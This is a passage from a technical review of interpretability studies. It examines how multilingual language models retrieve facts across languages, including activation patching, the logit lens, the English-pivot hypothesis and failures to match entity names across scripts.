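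The clearest results come from activation patching. Fierro and colleagues copied the final position's hidden state from an English run into another run, one layer at a time. They chose prompt pairs so that the model's answer would show what information the copied state contained.

| What differs between the prompts | State copied from | State copied into | Informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation and subject | "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | "Berlin": the state has the relation but no object. "Paris": it has the object |
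| Language and subject | "France's capital is" | The Spanish for "The capital of Germany is" | "Berlin" in English: the state has the output language but no object. "Paris" in Spanish: it has the object but no output language |
| Language and relation | "France's capital is" | The Spanish for "The official language of France is" | "Paris" in Spanish: the state has the relation but no output language |

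With both prompts in English, states from the middle layers led to "Berlin" and states from later layers to "Paris", so the states carried the relation before they carried the object. The switch to "Paris" coincided with the layers where the answer first became readable with the lens, so it's unlikely that the object was present earlier in a form the lens couldn't read.

When the languages differed, the two most informative outcomes were answers that took only the relation from the English state and answers that took the output language but not the object.

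| Language of the question | Relation without output language: EuroLLM / XGLM / mT5 | Output language without object: EuroLLM / XGLM / mT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 42% / 18% / 1% | 34% / 26% / 22% |
| Russian | 62% / 65% / 6% | 63% / 51% / 36% |
| Arabic | 53% / 40% / 2% | 66% / 39% / 32% |
| Korean | 71% / 41% / 2% | 76% / 47% / 32% |
| Vietnamese | 4% / 9% / 1% | 16% / 34% / 20% |

In EuroLLM and XGLM, inserting a state from an English question about a capital into a Russian prompt that asked for something else could make the model name the capital in Russian. The relation must therefore have a form that works in both languages, and it reaches the final position before the output language does. When the prompts differed only in language and subject, the models rarely gave the object from the French prompt in the language of the question. The rate never exceeded 9% in any model or language,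 which suggests that the output language arrives before the object.

Fierro and colleagues describe the state at this point as a function vector, an instruction such as "name the capital, in English" that the model applies to whatever subject the prompt contains. They conclude that the representations of subject and relation are largely independent of language, but that extracting the object depends on it. Copying the middle-layer state from an English prompt into a prompt in another language raised the probability of the right answer in some languages, when both prompts asked about the same relation. In those languages, the model's representation of the relation seems weaker than its English one, even for facts it knows.

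The order doesn't hold for mT5, where the relation and the output language reach the final position at about the same layers, roughly 15 to 21. Fierro and colleagues suggest that mT5's design explains this. Its decoder can attend to the encoder's finished output at every layer, so collecting the relation early has no advantage. In the other two models, the representations of the prompt change from layer to layer, so it may help to extract each piece of information where it is clearest.

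The percentages leave many cases unexplained. In two-thirds of the Spanish pairs, EuroLLM didn't give the English answer that would show the output language arriving before the object. Vietnamese, which is not among EuroLLM's training languages, hardly follows the pattern. Some samples are also small. XGLM's 41% for Korean is 19 of 46 pairs.

### When the output language enters

Wang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues see the output language take effect after the model has found the object. Fierro and colleagues find the output language represented at the final position before the object is. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies measure different things. A hidden state can encode that the answer should be in Russian while its top-ranked words are still English. The lens would show the output language only once a Russian word ranks first, whereas patching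 can detect it earlier.

Every copied state also came from an English run, which should favour the English object whether or not the model normally goes through English. The experiment therefore can't reveal an English step in a Russian run. Copying states from Russian runs into English ones would be a better test.

English may also behave differently from other output languages. *Language Defaults Before Content* studies translation in three newer models, using passages that each model translated well in one direction and badly in another. The researchers copied the final position's state from the good run into the bad one, and as a control did the same with a state from a good run on an unrelated passage. In Gemma-3 4B, copying either state at layers 15 and 16 was enough to switch the output to English, so its effect there was a general push towards English. From layer 17, only the state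 from the matching passage also improved the content. Most switches to languages other than English began at layers 22 to 24, and switches between close relatives such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk were rare.

On a reading-comprehension test with four possible answers, copying the state from a language in which Gemma had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, which confirmed where the content arrives. With a state from an unrelated question, accuracy stayed near chance (25%).

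If factual recall works the same way, Fierro and colleagues may have seen the output language appear before the object because the output language they copied was always English. For a Japanese answer, the model might determine the language later, which would fit the late switch of language that Wang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues observed. None of these studies tested this on factual questions.

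A model may retrieve the object in English and then convert it to the language of the question, which would affect measurements of which components extract it. Fierro and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the top word in an update matched the token that the model finally output. By this count, attention did most of the extracting in English, as in GPT-2, but in EuroLLM and XGLM the MLP blocks did most of it for most other languages. For a Russian question, only a Russian token would count, so if attention retrieved the English word and a later MLP block converted it, only the MLP block's update would be counted. Lu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since attention at layer 15 was especially important for extracting English answers and MLP blocks mattered more in the last layers. But the explanation remains untested in EuroLLM and XGLM.

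### How far the account generalises

The table lists the layers at which the object (or, in translation, the content) starts to appear, and the layers at which the model switches to the output language. Percentages are the layer number divided by the total number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Study | Object or content | Output language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | Wang and colleagues | 12 (38%) | 28 (88%) |
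| BLOOM-560M | 24 | Wang and colleagues | 15 (63%) | 19 (79%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | Lu and colleagues | 10 (36%) | 21 (75%) |
| Gemma-3 4B | 34 | *Language Defaults Before Content* | 17 (50%) | 24 (71%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | *Language Defaults Before Content* | 19 (59%) | 28 (88%) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | *Language Defaults Before Content* | 14 (44%) | 24 (75%) |

The order is the same in all six, and the switch to the output language always happens between 70% and 90% of the way through. The point where the object first appears varies much more. Part of that variation probably comes from the methods, because a word can start rising in the lens rankings well before the state that favours it can change another run's answer.

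All the models in the four studies are small and open, with at most 9 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues tested only one model, and Fierro and colleagues note that they did not examine the effects of model size or instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A larger model might go through the same steps, or it might store enough facts directly in Japanese to skip some of them.

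## Are facts retrieved in English or in a space that all languages share?

The English word for the answer ranked first at layer 21 in about three-quarters of the questions that Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly in other languages. This fits several accounts of what the middle layers do, which differ on where an answer can go wrong.

On a strict reading of the English-pivot hypothesis, the model translates a Japanese question into English, retrieves the fact as it would for an English question, and translates the answer back. It can mistranslate the subject or the answer, but once it has the right subject and relation in English, retrieval should succeed whenever it does for the same question asked in English.

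If the languages instead share a concept space that belongs to none of them, the model has to convert English questions into that space and the answers back out of it too. It would still answer best in English, because its training gave it far more English examples of both steps, but errors would occur in the same two places, subject resolution and rendering. The two views therefore predict nearly the same points of divergence. They differ on what researchers should see in the middle layers, and so on whether a missing English word there means that retrieval failed.

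Retrieval itself can diverge if the model processes languages separately. It might store a fact separately for English and Japanese, or store it for only one of them. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) attributes poor performance across languages to such processing.

### LLaMA2's detour through English

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) ran what they believed was the first empirical test of whether language models use English as an internal pivot. They gave all three sizes of LLaMA2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) prompts with only one sensible next word. The models had to translate a French, German or Russian word into Chinese after seeing four examples, fill a gap in a Chinese sentence, or repeat a Chinese word.

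The answers came from 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in LLaMA2, as are their English translations. The researchers could therefore use the logit lens to read the probability of each version directly, without confusing the two languages.

In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle and then declined. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's, and rose steeply in the last five layers. All three sizes of model showed this pattern, although the translation prompts didn't involve English.

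Wendler and colleagues did not conclude that LLaMA2 translates into English. The logit lens scores a token by how far the hidden state points in the direction of that token's vector, one row of the unembedding matrix. A state can also hold information in directions that barely affect any token's score. The lens misses this information, but later layers can use it. To estimate how much of a state $h$ the lens can read, they defined its token energy:

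$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\lVert \hat{U}h\rVert^2 / \lVert h\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\lVert \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}\rVert_F^2}.$$

Here $v$ is the size of the vocabulary (32,000 tokens), and the rows of $\hat{U}$ are the token vectors, scaled to length 1. The numerator is the average squared cosine similarity between the state and the token vectors, and the denominator is the same average among the token vectors. An energy of 100% would mean that the state is as close to the token vectors as they are to one another.

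The 70-billion-parameter model's translation into Chinese can be divided into three phases. Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads its probability across tokens, and would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely.

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Language with the highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
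| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

In layers 41 to 70, the logit lens decodes English words with high confidence, although the hidden state has low token energy, meaning that most of it lies outside the directions the lens decodes. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that each concept lies closer to its English word than to its Chinese one because the model saw much more English in training. On this view, concepts are biased toward English, but the model doesn't go through English words. The low token energy is consistent with such a concept space but doesn't show what the other directions contain.

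The detour through English may also come partly from the vocabulary. On the repetition task, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word, whereas in German, French and Russian the English word's probability rose first. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model relies less on English when the output language has single tokens for the words it needs.

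### English words in open-ended text

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) made the stronger claim that models make their main choices of meaning in a space close to English. They tested four other models on free text instead of single words. Each model generated 720 sentences by completing prompts. For each word, GPT-4o judged whether a close English equivalent appeared among the words that the logit lens read from the hidden states.

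When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model produced the French words, but it did not show English versions of grammatical words such as *du* and *le*. The lens often showed nouns and verbs in English, but in Llama and Aya it rarely did so for prepositions and articles.

The clearest comparison between models is for Mandarin, which shares no spellings with English.

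| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words with an English reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

Only Aya has Chinese among its main training languages, so the other three models were writing in a language their developers had not focused on. Schut and colleagues suggest that model size also matters, but they cannot separate its effect from that of training data, because their four models differ in both. Their measure counts only English equivalents, so it doesn't show how often French or German ones would appear by the same standard.

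Schut and colleagues next tested whether the English-like representations affect the output. They made steering vectors for 72 words, such as "animal", from sentences in five languages, and used them to push a model towards mentioning each word in a chosen output language, such as Dutch. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors made from sentences in the output language. The researchers reason that if all languages shared one space equally, the source language of the vector wouldn't matter.

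However, the result could also arise because the model turns English sentences into concepts more reliably than Dutch ones, which would make an English vector a cleaner estimate of the same shared concept. Vectors for the same topic made from different languages were in fact similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

Their last experiments used facts about the capitals of countries. Like Fierro and colleagues, they corrupted the subject's name with noise and then restored hidden states from the clean run. In all four models, the states that brought back the answer were in similar layers whatever the language of the question. One group was in the middle layers, at the country's name, and the other was in later layers, where the model seems to recall the capital.

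They also mixed the hidden states for the same question in two languages. The idea is that each state might be the sum of a part for the fact and a part for the language:

$$h_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\,h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{English}} = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\,z_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{English}}.$$

If this holds, any mixture still contains the full representation of "Ottawa", and only the language of the answer should change. Accuracy on the mixtures generally fell between the accuracies for the two languages, as the sum predicts. All four models were most likely to answer in English. These results suggest that the two languages' versions of a fact share much of their representation, at least for capitals that a model can name in both languages.

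### Moving a concept between languages

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that models place inputs with similar meanings near one another in the middle layers, whether the inputs are sentences in different languages, arithmetic, images or audio. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which a central hub in the brain combines information from regions that each handle one kind of input. On this hypothesis, the lens decodes the shared space into the model's dominant training language, so English readings are to be expected from a shared space in a model trained mostly on English.

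Dumas and colleagues used activation patching to test whether a concept exists separately from its language. Their experiment with "book" and "lemon" showed that LLaMA2 determines the output language before the concept, but this left two possibilities. The model might have one representation of "book" that works for every language, or it might have a German one and a Dutch one and translate between them. They distinguished the two by averaging over languages:

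1. They wrote five translation prompts for the same word, such as "book", with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and a different output language for each.
2. They ran the model on each prompt and saved its hidden states at the last token of the word to be translated.
3. They averaged the five states at each layer.
4. They ran the model on a new prompt that asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". At the last token of the French word, they replaced the hidden states with the averages, from a chosen layer to the last.
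5. They measured the probability of the Chinese word for "book".

If a state is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_\ell$, the average of $k$ such states is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}.$$

The concept remains intact after averaging across languages. If each language had its own version of "book", the average would match none of them, and the translation should get worse.

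The model gave the Chinese word for "book" a very high probability when the replacement started at any layer up to 15, even higher than when the states came from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement came from combining languages. Five other models also translated better from the averaged states, including the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 and the multilingual Aya 23 8B.

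Dumas and colleagues also inserted averaged states into prompts that asked for a definition. The model's definitions were about as close to those in a multilingual dictionary as the ones it gave when it saw the word itself, or closer.

These results are good evidence against a separate concept for each language, but they don't show whether the shared space is English or neutral. If LLaMA2 had already converted all five input words into something like the English "book", averaging would have worked just as well. Leaving English out of the prompts doesn't rule this out, since the conversion to English would happen inside the model. The experiments also use simple words in translation tasks, where the prompt supplies the concept and the model doesn't have to retrieve it.

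### Several Latin-script languages in BLOOM

If the English readings come from the training data, a model trained on less English should produce fewer of them. Wang and colleagues compared LLaMA2 with BLOOM, whose training data had a much smaller share of English. They ran factual questions from KLAR through both models, took the ten highest-ranked tokens at each layer, and used fastText, an automatic classifier, to identify each token's language.

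When the questions were in Chinese, English dominated LLaMA2's middle and upper layers. In BLOOM, those layers showed a mixture of languages, mainly Latin-script ones, including English, French, Spanish and German. Within each model, the mixture was similar whatever language the question was in. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models work in a concept space that need not match any one language.

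Classifying single tokens by language is error-prone, and the errors may exaggerate the variety in BLOOM. Wendler and colleagues point out that the token "an" is common in English, French and German. They avoided the problem by choosing words that belong to only one language, whereas Wang and colleagues classified whatever tokens ranked highest. But labelling errors would not easily explain why Latin-script words dominate for Chinese questions in a model trained on much less English.

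### How much of the English comes from the method

Most of this evidence relies on the logit lens, which captures only part of the hidden state. Bayazit and colleagues therefore compared it on the same states with the tuned lens and a Gaussian mixture model, which doesn't convert the states into words. For each layer, they fitted a distribution to the hidden states from up to 100 texts in each language. They then estimated the probability that a new state belonged to each language from how well it fitted that language's distribution. They studied up to 12 models and 27 languages.

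On translation prompts that didn't involve English, LLaMA2 often gave English words a relatively high probability across many layers. This tendency was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B, a more multilingual model. The models with a weaker tendency were more accurate on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in many languages, where LLaMA2 scored 27.7%, Aya 40.1% and Apertus 53.1%.

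The methods disagreed on the INCLUDE questions themselves, of which the researchers used 882 in ten languages other than English. The logit lens gave English considerably more probability than the Gaussian method did, and the Gaussian method favoured the language of the question. The gap was largest between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers. In Llama-3.1, the logit lens still gave English high probability in those layers, while the Gaussian method already favoured the question's language. The tuned lens also favoured the question's language, but that may be because it is trained to predict the final output.

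Bayazit and colleagues checked whether the choice of texts could explain the disagreement. They varied the subject area of the questions and the set of candidate languages, and compared models before and after instruction tuning. All of these mattered less than the choice of model or method.

Wendler and colleagues' token energy offers one explanation. If most of a middle-layer state points away from the token vectors, the lens picks up only the part that aligns with them, and that part can look English even if the rest does not. A method that uses the whole state can still find the language of the question.

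Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent way to tell which method is right. Their INCLUDE result may also not apply to factual recall, because they read the hidden states at five positions in the middle of each prompt, not at the final position, where the answer forms. A state halfway through a Turkish question may resemble other Turkish states simply because the model is still reading Turkish. The researchers also didn't change any hidden states, so they can't tell which differences affect the answer.

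### Aligning models that never shared a language

The experiments described so far used models that learned several languages together. Such a model could acquire a shared space because its languages use the same parameters, or because texts in every language describe the same world. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, 2026) separated these explanations by comparing small models that had each learned a single language from its own texts. Most were Goldfish models, each with 125 million parameters and a gigabyte of training text. In the main analysis, English made up at most 0.1% of the non-English models' training text.

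The researchers first compared how two models arrange the same sentences, using a measure that ignores rotation. The similarity in the last layer, averaged over 36 pairs of languages, was 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 for randomly paired sentences. For translated sentences, it was higher between related languages, such as English and German (0.82), than between Chinese and Arabic (0.64).

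They then looked for the rotation that best turns one model's states into the other's. With the states for one language in the rows of $X$ and the states for their translations in the rows of $Y$, this is

$$W^{\star} = \arg\min_{W^{\top}W = I} \lVert XW - Y\rVert_F^2.$$

The condition $W^{\top}W = I$ allows only rotations and reflections, so all distances and angles within a language stay the same. The researchers fitted each rotation on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. After rotation, the nearest state in the other model belonged to the right translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation.

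Finally, they tested whether a rotated state could transfer a fact between the models. The English model read "The capital of France is", and the researchers saved its states at the country's name and rotated them. The German model read the same sentence in German with a different country, and the researchers inserted the rotated states at that country's name. They counted a success if the probability of "Paris" went up.

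The rotated English states succeeded in 85% of 870 pairs of countries. Inserting the German model's own states for France succeeded in 98%, and inserting random states succeeded in about 50%. Unrotated English states did worse than chance. Across the German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models, the rotated states succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases, compared with 76% to 98% for each model's own states.

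Zhou and colleagues' measure doesn't establish their claim that the patch changes the German model's answer to the English model's in most cases. It counts a rise in the probability of "Paris" from 1% to 2% as a success even if the model still answers "Berlin". They also chose the layer where the patch starts separately for each target language, to get the best results. They fixed that layer in a further test from English into German, which covered seven kinds of fact, including capitals. The rotated states did better than random ones on all seven, but the difference was clear only for the four with the most data.

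Even with these limits, the experiment weakens one argument for the English pivot. The German model had almost no English to use as an intermediate step, yet the English model's states for a country partly worked in place of its own. Similar representations across languages are therefore not evidence of an English step. The states had to be rotated to work, which suggests that learning languages together mainly gives them common coordinates.

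The patch was at the country's name, so it most directly shows that two models can represent a *subject* in compatible ways. The German model may have retrieved the capital after receiving the representation of France, or the English state may already have contained information about Paris.

### What this means for finding the error

The evidence fits a concept space that languages largely share and that lies closer to English in models trained mainly on English. Answers can diverge when the model maps the question into this space or maps the answer out of it, and the same question in different languages may not reach exactly the same point. Dumas and colleagues got better results by averaging across languages, which suggests that the state from any one language contains some error that the others help to cancel. A Korean question might therefore produce a state that is recognisably about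 Austria but too imprecise to retrieve Vienna. Whether this is a failure of subject resolution or of retrieval is partly a matter of definition.

The English bias also affects how researchers classify errors. Lu and colleagues treated a wrong answer as a retrieval failure if the right English word did not appear in the middle layers. This is more reasonable for a model like LLaMA2 than for BLOOM or Aya. In a test by Schut and colleagues, Aya produced 59% of its Mandarin words without a close English equivalent appearing in the lens readings. That figure includes grammatical words, which rarely have a close equivalent, but it shows that a multilingual model can produce a word without a visible English step. In such a model, Lu and colleagues' criterion would mislabel some rendering failures as retrieval failures.

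## Do answers diverge because the model fails to identify the subject?

If a model doesn't connect *an-Nimsa*, the Arabic name for Austria, with what it learned about the country from English text, the later stages work from the wrong representation of the subject. Liu and colleagues propose that failures to match names across languages cause much of the inconsistency. They call this matching ability entity alignment and measured how closely it correlates with consistency in 12 models.

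### Translation as a measure of alignment

Researchers cannot see directly whether a model has connected two names, so Liu and colleagues used translation as a stand-in. They took all 2,619 KLAR facts and every pairing of the 17 languages, 136 pairs in total, and had each model translate the subject and the object in both directions. A prompt from Japanese to English gave the names of France, Serbia and Italy in both languages, followed by the Japanese name for the United Kingdom with the English side left blank. A translation counted as correct if the expected name appeared anywhere in the output. The subject alignment of a language pair is the average accuracy of the two directions:

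$$\text{Align}^{\text{sub}}(l_1, l_2) = \frac{\text{Acc}^{\text{sub}}_{l_1 \to l_2} + \text{Acc}^{\text{sub}}_{l_2 \to l_1}}{2}.$$

Object alignment works the same way. The models were three sizes each of Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The first three families were trained on many languages and OLMo 2 mainly on English.

In every model, language pairs with better alignment were also more consistent, with a correlation above 0.7 for subject alignment and above 0.5 for object alignment. Liu and colleagues suggest that subjects matter more because the subject is in the prompt and anchors the prediction. Some pairs had high alignment and low consistency, but hardly any had low alignment and high consistency.

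These correlations could arise without any causal link. A model trained on little Hebrew will probably be bad at translating Hebrew names, understanding the rest of a Hebrew question and writing Hebrew answers. Alignment and consistency would then be correlated even if the model identified every subject correctly. The 136 pairs are also not independent, because each language appears in 16 of them.

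### Alignment and consistency for individual facts

Liu and colleagues also compared alignment and consistency one fact at a time. They counted a fact as aligned for a language pair if translation of either its subject or its object succeeded in at least one direction. For facts that were not aligned, the models answered fewer than 10% correctly in both languages. The researchers conclude that alignment is nearly a precondition for consistency.

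Identifying the subject is not enough to produce a correct answer. Gemma 12B aligned over 99% of the facts but answered only 64% correctly in both languages. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to other abilities the model needs, such as representing the relation and retrieving the fact.

The 64% is a share of all facts, including those the model gets wrong in both languages, where there is no divergence to explain. The usual consistency measure leaves those facts out, and Gemma 12B scores 0.78 on it. Since the model gets 64% of facts right in both languages and averages 73% accuracy, it must get about 18% right in only one language and about 18% wrong in both. The table applies the same arithmetic to other models. Its middle two columns may be off by a point or two because the inputs are rounded.

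| Model | Right in both languages | Right in only one | Wrong in both | All four translations failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 35% | 32% | 33% | 6% |
| Gemma 12B | 64% | 18% | 18% | under 1% |
| Llama 8B | 60% | 22% | 18% | 1% |
| Qwen 8B | 52% | 26% | 22% | 2% |
| OLMo 1B | 12% | 30% | 58% | 41% |
| OLMo 13B | 24% | 38% | 38% | 12% |

In Gemma 12B, the facts for which every translation failed are far too few to explain the 18% of facts on which two languages diverge. In OLMo 13B, such facts could explain at most about a third of the divergence.

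But one success in four is a lenient test. For the fact about Austria's capital, a model passes if it can translate the Arabic name for Vienna, even if it fails to identify *an-Nimsa* as Austria. Gemma's 99% therefore doesn't show that it identified 99% of the subjects, and failed identification could cause more errors than the last column suggests.

The leniency also weakens the argument that consistency depends on alignment. In the Gemma and Qwen models, over 99% of the consistent facts were aligned. For a model like Gemma 12B, this figure would be high even if consistency didn't depend on alignment, because nearly all its facts were aligned. OLMo 13B gives better evidence, since it was consistent on 24% of all facts but on fewer than 10% of the non-aligned ones.

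Translation is also an imperfect test of whether a model has identified the entity behind a name. A model may recognise a Hebrew name but misspell its Greek equivalent, which looks like a failure to identify the entity. Conversely, a model can pass by copying a name such as "Berlin", which is spelled the same in English, French and Turkish. Unlike a factual question, a translation prompt also explicitly requests the equivalent name and includes three examples, so a model that links the two names when translating might not do so when answering a factual question.

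### Putting the English name in the question

To test causation, Liu and colleagues changed only the subject's name in the prompt. In one version, they replaced it with the English name, so that a Japanese question about France's capital contained the word "France". In the other, they kept the Japanese name and added "France" in brackets after it. The expected answer remained in Japanese. If the model had been failing to identify the subject, the English name should correct some of its errors.

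| Model | Accuracy, original question | Accuracy, name replaced | Accuracy, name added | Consistency, original | Consistency, name added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Llama 1B | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 1.7B | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
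| Qwen 8B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

Both changes raised accuracy in all 12 models, and adding the name always raised it more than replacing the name did. The gains were largest for languages in non-Latin scripts, where names share few or no tokens with their English versions.

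In the multilingual families, the gain from adding the English name shrinks as the models grow. Liu and colleagues infer that larger multilingual models already match names well, so the English name helps them less. In OLMo the gain grows with size, from 4 points of accuracy to 13. They explain that an English-centred model has difficulty getting from a foreign name to its English-like concepts, and that it needs enough capacity to use the help. OLMo 13B has probably learned many facts from English text that it can't retrieve from a Greek or Korean name, while OLMo 1B has fewer facts to retrieve.

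The gains also give a rough estimate of how many errors the name accounts for. Adding the English name reduced Gemma 12B's error rate from 27% to 24%, removing about one error in nine. In OLMo 13B, the error rate fell from 57% to 44%, or nearly one error in four. Most of the errors remained even with the English name added, though some of these must involve facts that the model doesn't have in any language.

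Liu and colleagues repeated the test in four models with Spanish and Japanese names in place of English ones. In OLMo 13B, adding the Spanish name raised accuracy from 0.43 to 0.53, close to the 0.56 with the English name, while adding the Japanese name raised it only to 0.45. Replacing the original name with the Japanese one cut accuracy to 0.27. The researchers take this as a sign that the shared concept space lies closer to languages with a lot of training data. But Spanish names are often similar or identical to English ones, as with "Austria", so a string the model has often seen may be enough to raise accuracy.

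The researchers also applied the logit lens to the middle layers and found that the correct object ranked higher when the question included the English name. This confirms that the answer became easier to reach, but it doesn't show which step improved, because they tracked the object and not the subject, and the lens is unreliable in the early layers where subject resolution mostly happens.

### Does the English name help with identification or with retrieval?

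An English name could help by telling the model which country the question is about. Or the model might already have identified the country from its Arabic name but have stored the fact in a form that only the English name retrieves.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. They trained models from scratch on two languages and inserted 2,048 invented facts into the training text, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. The researchers then estimated how much one appearance in language B improved the model's answers in language A, written $\beta_B$, and compared it with the effect of one appearance in A itself, $\beta_A$:

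$$\text{score}_{B \to A} = 100 \times \frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}.$$

A score of 100% means reading a fact in the other language is as good as reading it in the language of the question, and 0% means it doesn't help. A 360-million-parameter model trained on English and Arabic scored 0.9%, averaged over both directions. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.9%.

Gaber and colleagues then replaced the two languages with two copies of English. The copies had the same grammar and were split into the same tokens, but each token had a different number in each copy, so the model had no direct sign that the two were related. The scores were −2.6% for the small model and −1.5% for the large one, meaning no transfer. When the researchers forced the two versions of every token to share half of their starting vector, the score rose to 82.7%.

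A model like this would answer a question wrongly because the fact is attached to one set of tokens and the question uses another. Putting the first set in the question might well correct the answer. Gaber and colleagues did not test whether the model treats the two names as the same company, so it is unclear whether this is a failure of subject resolution or of retrieval. Real names probably transfer better than invented ones, because many texts name the same country or person in two languages side by side.

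Real entities show limited transfer too. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed particular facts from a Persian training corpus, continued training a model on the rest, and tested whether it could answer in Persian from what it had learned in English. Accuracy was close to chance for entities that were rare in the English text and limited even for very frequent ones, so a model can learn an entity well in English and still fail to answer about it in Persian.

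### Other tests that supply the name

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, ran a similar test on much larger models that write out reasoning before they answer. They used questions from ECLeKTic, which cover local knowledge that probably appears in a model's training data in only one or a few languages. They began each model's reasoning with the question's key entity, written in the language the knowledge came from. As a control, they used the same opening words without the entity.

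The name raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points across three models when the question and the source language used different scripts, and by 0.5 points when they used the same script. In Qwen3-235B, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 28.6% on cross-script questions and stayed at 32.7% on same-script questions. Across the three models, the name closed roughly a quarter of the gap between the two kinds of question. This share is approximate because the two groups contain different questions. The result fits the small gain in Gemma 12B, and again most of the gap remains after the model has the name.

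A larger change to the question has a much larger effect. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) translates KLAR into 18 Indian languages. For 11 of them, it also adds mixed questions that keep the Indian language's grammar but use English content words. Accuracy on the fully translated questions was up to 0.50 lower than in English. On the mixed questions, it was within about 0.05 of English, averaged over three models.

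The mixed questions put words such as "capital" in English as well as the subject's name, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of identifying the subject. But it suggests that, in languages a model knows poorly, much of the trouble may come from not understanding the rest of the question.

### A foreign name in an English sentence

Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, reversed the English-name test. They kept a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" in English but replaced "Paris" with the city's name in one of 52 other languages. They used RankC to compare the model's top-ranked next tokens with those for the all-English prompt. As a baseline, they removed the subject.

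This design tests the effect of the name more directly than a fully translated question does, since the relation and the expected answer stay in English. With German and Indonesian names, the predictions stayed fairly close to those for the English name. With Arabic and Tamil names, agreement was about as low as when the sentence had no subject, as if the model had gotten almost no information from the name.

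Ai and colleagues also measured this agreement across the layers. In a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, agreement for Arabic and Tamil names fell steadily. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it recovered from the middle layers onwards and then dropped at the last layer. An Arabic name may lead the model to continue in Arabic, so the drop at the last layer does not necessarily mean that the model failed to recognise the name.

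They then used activation patching. In four or five layers of each model, they picked out MLP neurons that strongly influenced the right answer and copied their values from the all-English run into the mixed run. This raised agreement in the larger versions of two older multilingual models, mT0 and XLM-R, but not in the smaller ones. In Llama 3, it raised agreement in the 1-billion-parameter model but not in the 8-billion one.

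These results can't show where the model misprocesses the name, because the researchers patched every position, in layers throughout the model. They also copied each token's values to the token at the same position in the other sentence. A Tamil name usually splits into more tokens than an English one, so many of the copied values probably belonged to a different word.

### Matching two names of one person across scripts

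In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could identify a person, without asking for any other fact. They collected 601 pairs of names, each pair belonging to one person, such as a famous name and a birth name. Every name had an established form in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. The task was to determine whether two names belonged to the same person. For comparison, the researchers also paired each person with someone else, who nearly always had the same occupation.

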